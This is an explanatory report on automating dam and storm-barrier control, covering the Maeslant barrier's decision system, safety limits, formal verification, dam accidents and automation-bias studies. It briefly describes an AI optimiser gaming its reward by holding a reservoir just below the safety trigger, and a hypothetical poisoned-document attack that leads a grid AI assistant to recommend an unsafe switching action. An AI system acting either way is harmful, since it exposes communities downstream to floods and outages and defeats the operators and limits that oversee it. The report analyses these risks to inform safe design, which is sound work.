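
The usual solution is to leave the AI out of the safety function. The AI looks for the best release, while simpler, certified equipment keeps it within safe limits or takes over when it approaches them. The certifier then has to understand only the simpler equipment, however complicated the AI is. The release filter described earlier is one way to enforce the limits.

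The limits have to account for what happens next, because a reservoir responds slowly. At the invented dam from the previous section, the inflow is 500 m³/s, the release is 150 and the release may rise by only 50 an hour. Even if the safety equipment ignored the channel limit, it would need six hours after the first increase to match the inflow. In that time, the lake would rise by:

(300 + 250 + 200 + 150 + 100 + 50) × 3,600 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.378 m

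To keep the lake out of surcharge, which begins at 203.0 metres, the safety equipment must take over by about 202.62 metres. At 202.9 metres, it would be too late to stop the rise within the ramp limit, even if every release the AI had ordered was legal. TR 5469 recommends using a barrier function, a method from control theory that identifies the conditions from which a system can still stay within its safe region.

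Such limits can be so cautious that they cancel the benefit of the AI optimiser. If the permitted range is very narrow, its output will mostly match what the limiter alone would produce.

A more serious objection is that the AI can increase the number of demands on the protection. An optimiser rewarded for storing water has a reason to keep the lake high, just below the level at which the safety equipment acts. Suppose the dam in the earlier example has an operator who fails one time in ten and a safety function that fails 5 times in 1,000. If the AI raises the number of threats from one in 10 years to one a year, the rate of overtopping becomes:

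1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

This is once in 2,000 years, ten times the tolerable rate, even though the certified equipment works as before. The owner would now need a SIL 3 function. TR 5469 uses a change in the demand rate as its example of level C, so an AI confined by certified limits doesn't automatically qualify for the lenient treatment at level D.

The AI could also reduce demands, for example by releasing water earlier before a storm. An owner following IEC 61511 would get little credit for this in the safety calculation, because the standard doesn't let anyone assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than about once in 11 years. The owner could still count the actual demands and withdraw the AI if they became more frequent than the calculation assumed. But with only a few demands in a decade, a dangerous increase could take years to notice,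 so near misses and corrections by the filter would be more useful early evidence.

### What do dam authorities require?

Dam guidance focuses more on keeping gates in working order than on failure probabilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses most non-federal hydropower dams in the United States, requires owners to operate every spillway gate and test the standby power under load at least once a year. FERC's *Testing and Reporting on Spillway Gate Operations* (2020) lets an inspector ask to see a gate move on standby power, and allows notarised proof of the past year's operation if a test during the inspection isn't feasible.

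An annual test is a useful minimum, but it isn't enough to establish a SIL. By the testing formula above, a single gate tested once a year could meet the SIL 3 target of 5 in 10,000 only if it developed a hidden fault less than once in 1,000 years.

FERC's rule on gate testing doesn't require anyone to be stationed at the dam. Its cybersecurity guidance expects owners of higher-consequence projects to identify whether they monitor or control key dam, reservoir or generation functions remotely or automatically, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Draft Revised Cybersecurity Guidance for Hydropower Projects* (2026). The guidance thus allows remote operation but expects owners to secure it. Lower-consequence projects are generally exempt from this section of the guidance unless they connect to the controls of a higher-consequence project. An AI that coordinated several dams could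 create such a connection and bring a lower-consequence dam under this section.

The Corps rates spillways with a method that ranks gates and their supporting equipment by importance to dam safety, which helps managers decide what to repair first. The Corps' staffing requirements can be specific to a dam, like the two-operator rule at Seven Oaks.

The Bureau of Reclamation has required at least two trained operators for each of its dams. One can fill in when the other is absent, but the requirement doesn't guarantee that either will be at the dam when a controller fails at night.

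The International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), an association of national committees, publishes bulletins on operating gates and other hydraulic structures. The bulletins advise owners and regulators, so ICOLD can recommend on-site staff but can't require them. An owner who includes an operator's response in the safety calculation therefore has to show that someone can reach the controls in time, even where no rule requires staff on site.

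## When should the machine make the final decision?

The Maeslant barrier can close without a human order. It is a pair of floating gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, in the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. A computer forecasts the water level, decides whether to close the gates and operates them while a team watches. About 2 million people depend on the barrier, according to *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure* (Waasdorp, 2025).

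### How does the barrier decide to close?

BOS, whose Dutch initials stand for "decision and support system", decides when to close the Maeslant Barrier. Every ten minutes, it uses readings from weather stations and buoys to forecast water levels near Rotterdam and Dordrecht, according to CGI, the company that manages it. BOS orders a closure if it forecasts more than 3.0 metres above NAP at Rotterdam or more than 2.9 metres above NAP at Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency that owns and operates the barrier. NAP is the Dutch reference level, which is close to average sea level.

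Preparations start at lower forecast water levels. The system switches from rest to operational at a forecast of 2.30 metres, and the team comes to the site at 2.60 metres, as Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues explain in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier*. The timing of the closure depends on the Rhine: in normal flow, the barrier closes when the sea reaches 2 metres. When the flow exceeds 6,000 m³/s, it closes around slack water, when the current turns, to leave more room behind the gates for river water.

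A second system, BesW, carries out the decision, and each bank has its own copy. BesW floods the dock until the gate floats, then opens the dock door. Another system, BesL, drives the machine that pushes the gate into the channel. BesW then lets water into the gate until it sinks to the riverbed.

BOS also notifies the port of what it is about to do. In *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods to the design*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues say they first specified that BOS could not start flooding the dock until the harbour control centre had confirmed the message. Experts on the system corrected them. If no confirmation arrives in time, BOS issues a warning and continues, so the port can't stop a closure by not replying.

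The team on site can stop an automated operation. It may step in if BOS, the decision system, fails or seems about to make a wrong decision. Operators can also take local control of individual devices, but only if BesW, the control system, allows it. At a dam with a selector switch, local control normally takes precedence over the computer.

### Which closures were automatic?

BOS made its first closure decision at the normal threshold during Storm Pia in December 2023. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on the storm, give the times:

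| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December, about 01:00 | BOS pages the team |
| About 03:00 | The team is in place, and the expected closing time is 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives an early warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates leave their docks |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rest on the riverbed |
| 22 December, about 04:00 | The gates float again and start to return |
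| About 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

BOS controlled the whole closure, and the team had no reason to intervene.

Rijkswaterstaat dates the barrier's first closure to 2007, and Goorden and colleagues mention another during a storm in January 2018. But according to Bakker (who works for Rijkswaterstaat), Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, every closure before December 2023 was either a test or one in which the manager intervened. The storm report more narrowly calls December 2023 the first automatic closure "at the normal closing level". These descriptions would both be accurate if staff had intervened earlier by lowering the threshold and letting BOS do the rest. The weather institute KNMI (2023) called the December closure the barrier's first for high water, which overlooks the 2018 storm.

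One success in 26 years is weak evidence of reliability. A barrier that failed one time in ten would still have had a 90 percent chance of closing that night. The closure held the water at Rotterdam to a peak of 2.44 metres, but nobody could then measure how high it would have risen with the gates open, or confirm that closing them was necessary.

The national warning centre's forecast for Rotterdam that morning was exactly 3.00 metres, which may be a rounded figure. The rule requires a forecast above 3.00 metres for closure, so a person who applied it strictly to that forecast would have left the barrier open. BOS, which makes its own calculation, ordered the closure.

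### Where does the one-in-1,000 figure come from?

The designers automated the barrier because they thought people would make too many mistakes. The evidence usually given is from *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods to the Design* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999), which puts a person's chance of failure at one in 1,000 for a complex task such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. The paper cites no study for this figure. Two of its three authors worked for CMG, the company that built BOS and later became part of CGI. CGI now calls the figure "scientifically proven", also without citing a source.

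*Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) traces the decision to automate the barrier to the contractor's design documents of 1989. The contractor had to keep the chance of a failed closure below one in 1,000 for the whole barrier, and chose a fully automatic procedure to avoid human error. If a person failed once in 1,000 decisions, human error alone would use up the entire allowance and leave nothing for faulty pumps or a power cut. The argument holds as long as people fail roughly that often or more, so it doesn't need a precise figure.

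BOS had to do better, with targets that Chaudron and colleagues give as less than one failure to close in 10,000 and less than one failure to open in 100,000. The target for opening is stricter because river water trapped behind the closed gates could destroy the barrier. CGI gives the target for failing to close as one in 100,000 too, and reports a reliability of more than 99.995 percent per operation, which means fewer than 5 failures in 100,000. That meets the 1999 target of one in 10,000 but doesn't show that BOS meets the target of one in 100,000.

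The barrier as a whole fell far short of its original requirement. In 2003, the Dutch nuclear consultancy NRG estimated that it would fail to close about one time in ten. The designers had assumed a single failure probability for all the software, but NRG estimated one for each software task, and even the lowest of these was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a stronger safety organisation than Rijkswaterstaat had set up. An official study, *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (de Deugd, 2006), confirms that the barrier didn't meet the requirement.

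Rijkswaterstaat then relaxed the requirement to one failure in 100, after calculating that this would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. In 2006, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked whether the agency had been assuming one failure in 100 internally since about 2001 and, if so, why it hadn't told parliament.

To meet even the looser requirement, Rijkswaterstaat began to count on people to repair or work around faults during a closure, although the designers had removed people to avoid human error. The looser requirement also weakens the original case for automation, because a human error rate of one in 1,000 would now be only a tenth of the allowed failure rate.

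Human error rates also vary. In a simple calculation, Waasdorp varied the training of the people who step in when the barrier's equipment fails. The barrier's median chance of failing to close was 1 in 100 with ordinary training, and the upper end of the range was 35 in 100 with poor training.

### What does a proof of the software cover?

Tests can't show that BOS is as reliable as it needs to be, because they would take at least 2,000 years by CGI's estimate. An alternative is formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the software and prove that it has certain properties, for example that a pump never starts while a valve is shut. In one form, model checking, a program examines every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it produces the sequence of events that led there. Interreg North Sea (2026), a European research programme, describes the result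 as proof or disproof of "the correctness of the model". Proving the model correct doesn't guarantee that the barrier itself will work correctly.

The builders of BOS used formal methods in the 1990s, mainly to write precise specifications. They wrote 20,000 lines of specification and 450,000 lines of program code, but didn't fully prove any line of the code correct. Goorden and colleagues found that the builders left the rules for when and how to close the barrier as ordinary text. Researchers later found discrepancies between the code that determines whether the water level is too high and its formal specification.

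Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) went much further in *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*. They turned Rijkswaterstaat's own specification, which contains about 15,000 lines of PLC code, into a model of about 5,000 lines with roughly 500 trillion possible states. They then checked 40 properties, such as whether the system treats the dock door as open only when at least two limit switches agree.

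Thirty-six properties held as first worded, and three more held after the researchers corrected their wording. Barrier experts had deliberately made one of these three false to test whether the method would catch the mistake, and it did. The last property came from an outdated specification and no longer applied.

The work also exposed a fault in the specification. If some pumps malfunctioned, the system could run more pumps at once than the electricity budget allowed. Such a fault could go unnoticed for years at a barrier that closes mainly for tests, and might then appear in a storm, when other equipment was already failing.

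The proof has gaps that matter for deciding who should have the final say:

- It covers a specification. Programmers could still introduce errors when they write the new control software from it.
- The model omits messages to operators, so the proof doesn't show that the team would find out about a fault.
- The model leaves out some combinations of failed pumps and valves, and it simplifies sensor readings and timing.
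- It assumes that BOS sends its instructions in a sensible order. For example, the modelled BOS never tells a gate to leave while the dock door is closed, although Rijkswaterstaat's specification allows that instruction.

The storm forecast is also outside the proof, because BesW acts on BOS's order whether or not the forecast behind it is right. Mooyaart models the chance that a forecast error prevents a necessary closure:

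chance of no closure order = 1 − Φ((actual peak − closing level) ÷ σ)

σ is the typical forecast error, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues give an error formula for a model that staff use to plan maintenance. For a surge the size of Pia's, the formula gives a σ of about 0.25 metres. With that error and a closing level of 3.0 metres, BOS would miss half of storms that peaked at exactly 3.0 metres, about 2 percent of those that reached 3.5, and about 0.1 percent of those that reached 3.75.

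Most errors therefore happen when they matter least, because the closing level is lower than the level at which the dikes behind the barrier are expected to fail. The calculation assumes that forecasts are as accurate in extreme storms as in ordinary ones, which is hard to check for storms that have never happened.

No proof can establish that 3.0 metres is the right threshold either. A lower threshold gives more protection but interrupts shipping more often, and people have to decide how to balance the two. When the barrier proved less reliable than planned, Rijkswaterstaat's *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding* examined whether lowering the threshold to 2.80 metres could compensate.

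### Who should back up whom?

The Eastern Scheldt barrier uses the opposite arrangement. People decide when to close its 62 gates, and an automatic emergency system closes them if people don't.

During Storm Pia, the barrier team received an automatic message at 10:11 forecasting a peak of 3.20 metres that evening, above the barrier's closing level of 3.00 metres. For much of the day, the team didn't know whether it could reopen the gates at the next low tide or would have to keep them shut until after a second high tide. The gates can open only when the sea is lower than the water inside, and the forecast low tide was unusually high. The sea fell just far enough for the gates to open.

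If the only concern is a missed closure, it doesn't matter whether the person or the machine goes first. Suppose a person misses one necessary closure in 1,000 and a machine misses one in 10,000. If their mistakes are independent and either can close the barrier, both will fail once in 10 million storms:

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

If the person can also cancel the machine's closure and wrongly does so once in 1,000 storms, the barrier will stay open about once in 1,000 storms, ten times as often as with the machine alone. A backup that can only order closures therefore protects much better against a missed closure than a supervisor who can also cancel them, although the backup can't stop a needless closure.

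The Maeslant team can close the barrier if BOS fails, and it can also intervene if BOS "seems" about to decide wrongly. The second power gives the team most discretion when the forecast is close to 3.0 metres, because the right decision is then uncertain and a competent team could disagree with BOS in good faith.

### What favours the machine?

Automatic load shedding on the power grid has to act before an operator could respond, so speed is a strong argument for letting the machine decide. That argument is weak at the Maeslant barrier, where BOS paged the team 19 hours before the gates moved, which left people plenty of time to decide.

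Reliability is a better argument for automation, but its strength depends on the task. A computer can repeat the same calculation every ten minutes for years without tiring. The Maeslant team assembled at 03:00 and stood down about 27 hours later, "tired but satisfied". But in the barrier's current fault tree, which maps the combinations of failures that could keep it open, Waasdorp found that the most likely path starts with the software that moves the dock doors. The estimate for that software comes from an outdated method, so the ranking may change, but automating a human decision still leaves the risk that the software itself will fail.

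The best argument for BOS is that pressure to keep the channel open does not affect its decision. Closing the channel costs millions of euros, according to CGI. An official who closed it for a storm that then weakened would have to explain the cost to the port, and so would have a reason to wait for one more forecast. BOS applies a fixed threshold, which lets officials weigh shipping against flood risk in advance, on a calm day when no ships are waiting.

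The port can still press for a higher threshold, and residents for a lower one. But they can argue over months and leave a written record, whereas an urgent phone call to the person on duty may leave no record.

### What favours a person?

BOS can respond only to situations that its designers anticipated. Suppose a ship loses power and drifts between the gates an hour before they are due to close. Closing might crush the ship and damage a gate, and waiting might let the sea in. The team could call a tug, ask how many people were on board and delay the closure for twenty minutes, but BOS could do this only if someone had written a rule for it.

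The barrier has also never faced a storm as severe as the one it was designed for. The four experts Waasdorp consulted ranked storm conditions and human decisions among the largest sources of doubt about its reliability. One disagreed with the others about human decisions, arguing that they could make a closure more likely. Four experts are too few to settle the question.

Shared software faults are another reason to keep people involved. BOS runs on two computers, but as with a hot standby, the second computer doesn't protect against an error in the program they share. The two copies of BesW follow the same specification, so an error like the one in the pump controls could affect both banks. The south bank's copy also receives its commands through the north bank's copy. A trained person is less likely to make the same error as the program if they have information from another source.

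Knowledge of the software can also disappear while the software keeps working. Goorden and colleagues report that Rijkswaterstaat's industrial partners no longer have enough expertise in the 1990s methods to fully understand BOS's formal specifications. The owner can test the barrier every year and still lose the ability to judge whether a change to the program is safe.

BOS compares a forecast with a number that officials approved, and those officials can explain why they chose it. BOS doesn't itself weigh Rotterdam's safety against the port's income. The need for an accountable judgement is therefore a much weaker objection to BOS than to a learned controller that makes its own trade-off between two harms during a storm, because no official would have approved the controller's trade-off.

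### Would a reservoir meet the same conditions?

The Maeslant decision is unusually easy to delegate to a machine. Decisions at a multipurpose reservoir, which stores water for supply or power and also holds back floods, share only some of the features that make the Maeslant decision easy to delegate.

| Maeslant barrier | Multipurpose reservoir |
|---|---|
| The choice is to close or stay open | Managers choose how much water to release and when, often over several days |
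| A needless closure delays ships, while a missed one can flood a city | Releasing too much can flood people, and releasing too little can endanger the dam |
| The gates can reopen within hours | Nobody can take back water that has gone downstream |
| One agency owns the barrier, operates it and applies a single threshold | The owner, the regulator and the water users may be separate bodies with different aims |
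| The final decision depends on a forecast about a day ahead | Lake Mendocino needs reliable forecasts three to five days ahead |
| Staff can rehearse a full closure every year | Staff can test the gates, but a full flood release could itself cause a flood |
| The team has hours to step in | This is often true, but not in a flash flood |

The second row matters most. At the Maeslant barrier, officials can make BOS more cautious by lowering the threshold for closing the gates, which mainly causes more delays for ships. Even there, caution has a limit, because gates that stay shut too long trap the river water behind them. At a reservoir, there may be no safer direction in which to move the threshold.

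Reservoir managers release water throughout the year, so an owner can compare a program's proposals with thousands of real decisions before giving it any control. The Maeslant storm barrier, by contrast, closed automatically for a storm only once in its first 26 years. However, few of the decisions at a reservoir are made during rare floods.

The decision to use extra winter storage at Lake Mendocino, which has a fixed limit, is closer to the Maeslant case than some other reservoir decisions are, but the Corps still leaves it to its own staff.

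The closest match is a reservoir that is still rising after its flood control space has filled. Protecting the dam is then the only remaining priority, and a simple rule, such as matching the release to the inflow, can be approved in advance. The trigger can be a measured water level instead of a forecast, as at the Ramspol barrier, which Mooyaart identifies as the exception among storm surge barriers. A machine could apply that rule even if nobody could reach the dam. Unlike a needless closure at Rotterdam, however, a release triggered by a false reading could flood an occupied valley, so the case for letting the machine act alone depends on how well its sensors can prevent such readings.

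## Can a supervising operator catch an automatic system's mistake?

A person supervising an automatic system has to notice a mistake, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and stop the machine before anyone gets hurt. Two accidents show how this can fail. At Cleveland Dam in Canada in 2020, a gate opened too far, and staff needed 16 minutes to close it. At the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in 2005, staff could stop the pumps remotely, but their screens showed the water about four feet lower than it was.

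### Cleveland Dam

Cleveland Dam, owned by the regional authority Metro Vancouver, stores drinking water above the Capilano River in North Vancouver. The spillway has one drum gate, a hollow steel structure 21 metres wide that floats on water in a chamber beneath it. Filling the chamber raises the gate to hold back the lake, and draining it lowers the gate so the lake spills over the top.

The kind of gate used at Cleveland Dam falls open if something goes wrong, as a former Metro Vancouver engineer explained in CTV News' *Order to improve safety at Cleveland Dam apparently ignored* (2020). That helps protect a dam from overfilling, but at Cleveland it sends the water into a canyon where people fish.

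In 2001, a valve that controls the gate dropped open, and the rising river trapped four fishermen. The province's workplace safety agency ordered Metro Vancouver to assess the risks and write safety procedures covering gate locking and warning alarms. Metro Vancouver also replaced the gate's mechanical controls with an automatic electronic system. According to Metro Vancouver, the gate unexpectedly released water again in June 2002, while staff were commissioning that system.

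The owner then added a river gauge below the dam, duplicate measuring systems, video cameras, and internal alarms for the lake level and the gate's position. It considered a public warning system but rejected it because of technical difficulties. These details come from the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, which Metro Vancouver's own staff reviewed. The owner reported no similar release for almost two decades.

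On October 1, 2020, staff were working on the gate and its controls, and had locked the gate while they did so. Mackin, in *Timeline revealed in Metro Vancouver's deadly Capilano River surge*, gives the times from an internal e-mail:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:21 pm | The gate re-engages and moves past its set point |
| 1:46 pm | The gate is fully open |
| 1:52 pm | Staff start to close it manually |
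| 2:08 pm | The gate is closed |

The flow just below the dam rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres per second. The gauge there recorded a 2.2-metre rise in the water level, while a witness described a rise of about three metres in three minutes. The water swept at least five people downstream, and a father and son died.

Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Updates* (2023) blames human error in programming the gate's control system. The owner later dismissed three employees. Burnaby Now's *Metro Vancouver installing warning alarms following Cleveland Dam tragedy* (2021) describes "a series of software and human errors".

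Operators ran the Cleveland Dam gate from a control room at Seymour Falls Dam, which received data from Cleveland automatically. The instruments added after 2002 could have shown the gate moving past its set point. But in automatic mode the gate routinely raised and lowered itself, almost continuously in wet weather, so an operator had to recognise that this particular movement was wrong.

According to the internal e-mail, manual closing began 31 minutes after the gate passed its set point. According to the case study, the gate started to lower at about 1:40, which would make the delay about 12 minutes. Neither account includes the time when someone first noticed the problem, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the delay was spent noticing it and how much was spent deciding what to do.

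### Taum Sauk

The Taum Sauk plant pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir and later lets it run back down through turbines to make electricity. In 2005, its owner, AmerenUE, ran it remotely. Dispatchers in St. Louis decided when to pump, and operators at Bagnell Dam started and stopped the machines. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so the only way to prevent an overflow was to stop the pumps in time.

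*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an investigation for FERC, traced the failure to sensors that AmerenUE had installed in 2004 along with a new waterproof liner. The sensors sat deep in the reservoir, inside plastic pipes, and measured the pressure of the water above them. AmerenUE didn't bolt the pipes to the wall because that would have made holes in the liner. Currents from the pumps probably pushed the pipes sideways, and as the pipes bent, they pulled the sensors up. A sensor that has risen by one foot has one foot less water above it, so the computer shows a water level one foot too low.

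The backup was a pair of probes near the top of the wall. At first, water touching either probe would stop the pumps. The protection then became weaker in several steps:

1. On November 30, 2004, the lower probe stopped a pump when the displayed level was 1,595.0 feet.
2. The next day, a contractor's engineer added a one-minute delay, to prevent intermittent stops, and reported raising the probes.
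3. By February 2005, both probes had to stay wet for a minute before the pumps would stop.
4. By the end of September 2005, the probes were at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet, while the lowest point of the wall was at 1,597.0.

The reservoir therefore had to overflow before the backup could work. FERC had received a drawing that put the probes at 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 feet, both just below the lowest point of the wall, so the backup would have looked adequate to a regulator who checked the paperwork.

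Hendron and colleagues found no record of who had moved the probes to their final position, or why. In an e-mail from October 2005, an employee recalled choosing levels at which ordinary waves "wouldn't cause nuisance trips". According to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*, a later report concluded that employees had effectively disabled the alarms to keep the plant running at full capacity. The two explanations are compatible, since every unnecessary stop reduces output.

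Staff had also known for weeks that the level readings were wrong. On September 25, as the remains of Hurricane Rita passed, workers saw water pouring over the wall and described it as "Niagara Falls". Two days later, the plant superintendent found the water within four inches of the top of the wall while the controls showed a normal full reservoir. Staff added 0.4 feet to the readings. In early October they saw that the pipes had bent, understood that this made the readings too low, and lowered the last pump's shutoff level from 1,596 to 1,594 feet. By November 23 they had the materials for a repair but had trouble scheduling it, and the diver might not have been available until the new year.

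The reservoir's level sensors kept moving. On the morning of December 13, while the water was still, a pressure gauge in the pipe down to the turbines indicated a level 4.2 feet higher than the sensors did. At about 11:20 that night, the displayed level stopped rising for about 12 minutes, although both pumps were running and should have raised the water by about two feet.

The first pump stopped automatically at about 4:40 the next morning. Water probably began flowing over the lowest part of the wall at about 5:07. At 5:15, when the display read 1,593.7 feet, an operator stopped the second pump by remote control. The embankment gave way at about the same time, and the reservoir emptied in roughly 25 minutes. The operator logged abnormal readings at 5:38, three minutes before someone called the emergency services about water on a highway.

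The operator supervising the automatic stop had followed instructions to stop the pump just before the computer would have. But the operator used the same false reading as the computer and therefore didn't count as a separate layer of protection.

### How much time does a supervisor need?

| | Cleveland Dam | Taum Sauk |
|---|---|---|
| What operators could see | Data sent to a control room at another dam, from a system with internal alarms for lake level and gate position | The reservoir level as a number and a graph, about four feet too low by the end |
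| Time to act | At most 25 minutes before the gate was fully open | Almost six hours after the graph went flat, but only minutes after the overflow began |
| Means of stopping | Manual closing, which took 16 minutes | A remote command to stop the pumps, plus an automatic stop and a backup that both failed to act |

In both cases, supervision could prevent harm only if:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time for the equipment to move < time until harm

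A delay in any term on the left leaves less time for the others. Deciding includes getting any permission needed, and the last of these terms accounts for any limit on how fast a gate may move.

At Cleveland Dam, the fully open gate took 16 minutes to close, but the river rose about three metres in three minutes. Once the surge had reached people, no operator could have saved them by closing the gate. An early correction would have been much quicker. If the gate moved at a steady rate, it had covered about a fifth of its eventual overshoot five minutes after passing its set point, and staff could have reversed that in roughly three minutes.

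At Taum Sauk, the pumps could stop quickly, but a false water-level reading meant the automatic stop would come too late. With one pump running, the water rose a foot in about 15 minutes. Accurate sensors would have triggered the automatic stop at 1,594 feet, 45 minutes before the water reached the lowest part of the wall. But the sensors read four feet low, so when the water reached that point, the display showed 1,593 feet and the automatic stop was still 15 minutes away.

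The time until harm also depends on the river. When a drum gate opened by mistake at Cresta Dam in California in 1997, the river a mile downstream took 40 minutes to rise 13.5 feet. Rescuers lifted two people out by helicopter, and nobody was injured, according to *Drum gates are complex mechanical systems that must be carefully operated*.

The same source describes a case where people did contain an unwanted release. In March 2016, debris blocked the water intake for the gates at Rock Creek Dam, upstream of Cresta. Both gates fell fully open during a storm, and the flow peaked at about 27,000 cubic feet per second, up from an average of 15,800. Staff controlled the extra water by operating the gates at Cresta by hand, and it caused no flooding or damage. Unlike the staff at Cleveland Dam, they had a second set of gates that the blockage hadn't affected.

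Operators have more time for most dam decisions than for a sudden fall in grid frequency, but less than the 19 hours the Maeslant barrier's team had in 2023. An owner can therefore time each step of an operator's response in a drill and compare the total with the time until harm, instead of assuming that having a person in the control room is enough.

### Why is a reliable machine hard to supervise?

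A supervisor who has enough time to step in must also be paying attention and know what to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation makes both less likely. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens, and they lose skills they don't use, so operators get little practice at taking over, which is the hardest part of their job.

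Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a leak, for example, holds the readings steady until it can correct no further. If the owner installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it is unclear how an operator can judge those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so seldom have to intervene.

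Cleveland Dam fits the argument fairly well. After almost two decades without a similar release, few staff could have had any practice stopping one. Taum Sauk fits it less well, because staff had noticed the fault, diagnosed it correctly and ordered the parts. But while the sensors awaited repair, they neither stopped using the reservoir nor left a much larger margin. Better vigilance in the control room might have helped on the last night, but managers had had more than two months to act since the September overflow.

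### Do people notice when automation is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automatic system's output instead of checking other information. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't raise an alarm, or to take a wrong action because the system recommended it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students carried out a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that warned them of events they needed to deal with. The aid was usually right, and all the students had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using the aid responded to the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the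 time.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to steer and manage fuel in a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, whether high or low, and 82 percent when it alternated between high and low. Other participants, who only had to watch the gauges, detected failures very well. The effect of having other tasks matters in a control room, where an operator may be running several plants or answering the telephone.

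The participants were laboratory volunteers who faced several failures in a short session. Dam operators know their equipment much better but may go years without a serious fault, so the percentages don't apply directly to them.

AI advice adds another difficulty because it can come with a convincing explanation. Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second, although all the doctors had been trained in using AI. The trial was small and used only written cases, but doctors, like operators,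 are expected to catch the machine's mistakes.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same thing could happen on a power grid. In its scenario, an attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant uses, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, short of time and facing too many alarms, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a person's approval is a weak safeguard if that person has no other source of information.

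### Do operators lose the ability to take over?

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Participants who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure than those who had kept some of the decision for themselves. This suggests that a dam operator who helps choose water releases will take over faster than one who only watches a program choose them.

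Skills fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. An operator who opens a gate by hand once a year may remember how to work the hoist but no longer be able to estimate how much water to release.

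A newer study found signs of a decline in skill after only a few months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths in the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

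### What makes supervision work better?

Better displays could have helped most at Taum Sauk. The operators' graph showed the water level holding steady while two pumps were running, but all but one of the people interviewed said they had never seen anything unusual on their graphs. The other remembered readings that froze until someone reset them. A program could have compared the measured rise with the rise expected from the pumps and sounded an alarm within minutes. It could also have compared the reservoir sensors with the gauge in the turbine pipe whenever the water was still. The plant already had the data for both checks.

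At a dam with a drum gate, the equivalent is an alarm on how fast the lake or river level is changing. *Drum gates are complex mechanical systems* recommends such alarms, along with operators trained to recognise programming errors and faulty sensors. It also suggests stationing people at the dam when a storm is approaching, if that is safe.

An alarm set at a lower water level gives operators more time, about 15 minutes per foot at Taum Sauk, but it also causes more false alarms. The backup there became useless partly because people were trying to prevent unnecessary stops. The owner should treat moving a probe or lengthening a delay as a change to the operating rules, and someone should check the equipment as well as the drawing. A November 2004 survey gave the height of the lowest wall panel, but the people who set the probes apparently didn't use it.

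Drills can make operators check an automatic system more carefully. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 participants a computer aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Some had experienced the aid's failures during training, while others had only been told it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, though the training didn't eliminate insufficient checking. A dam owner could run a similar drill by feeding a false level reading into a simulator and timing how long the crew takes to find it.

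Bainbridge suggested regular manual control, or practice on a simulator where that isn't possible. Given what the airline pilots forgot, practice should include making the decisions. Operators could work out a release from the inflow and the lake level before seeing the program's answer, which would also give them an independent figure to compare with it. This takes time, and it would not help with a failure that is over in three minutes.

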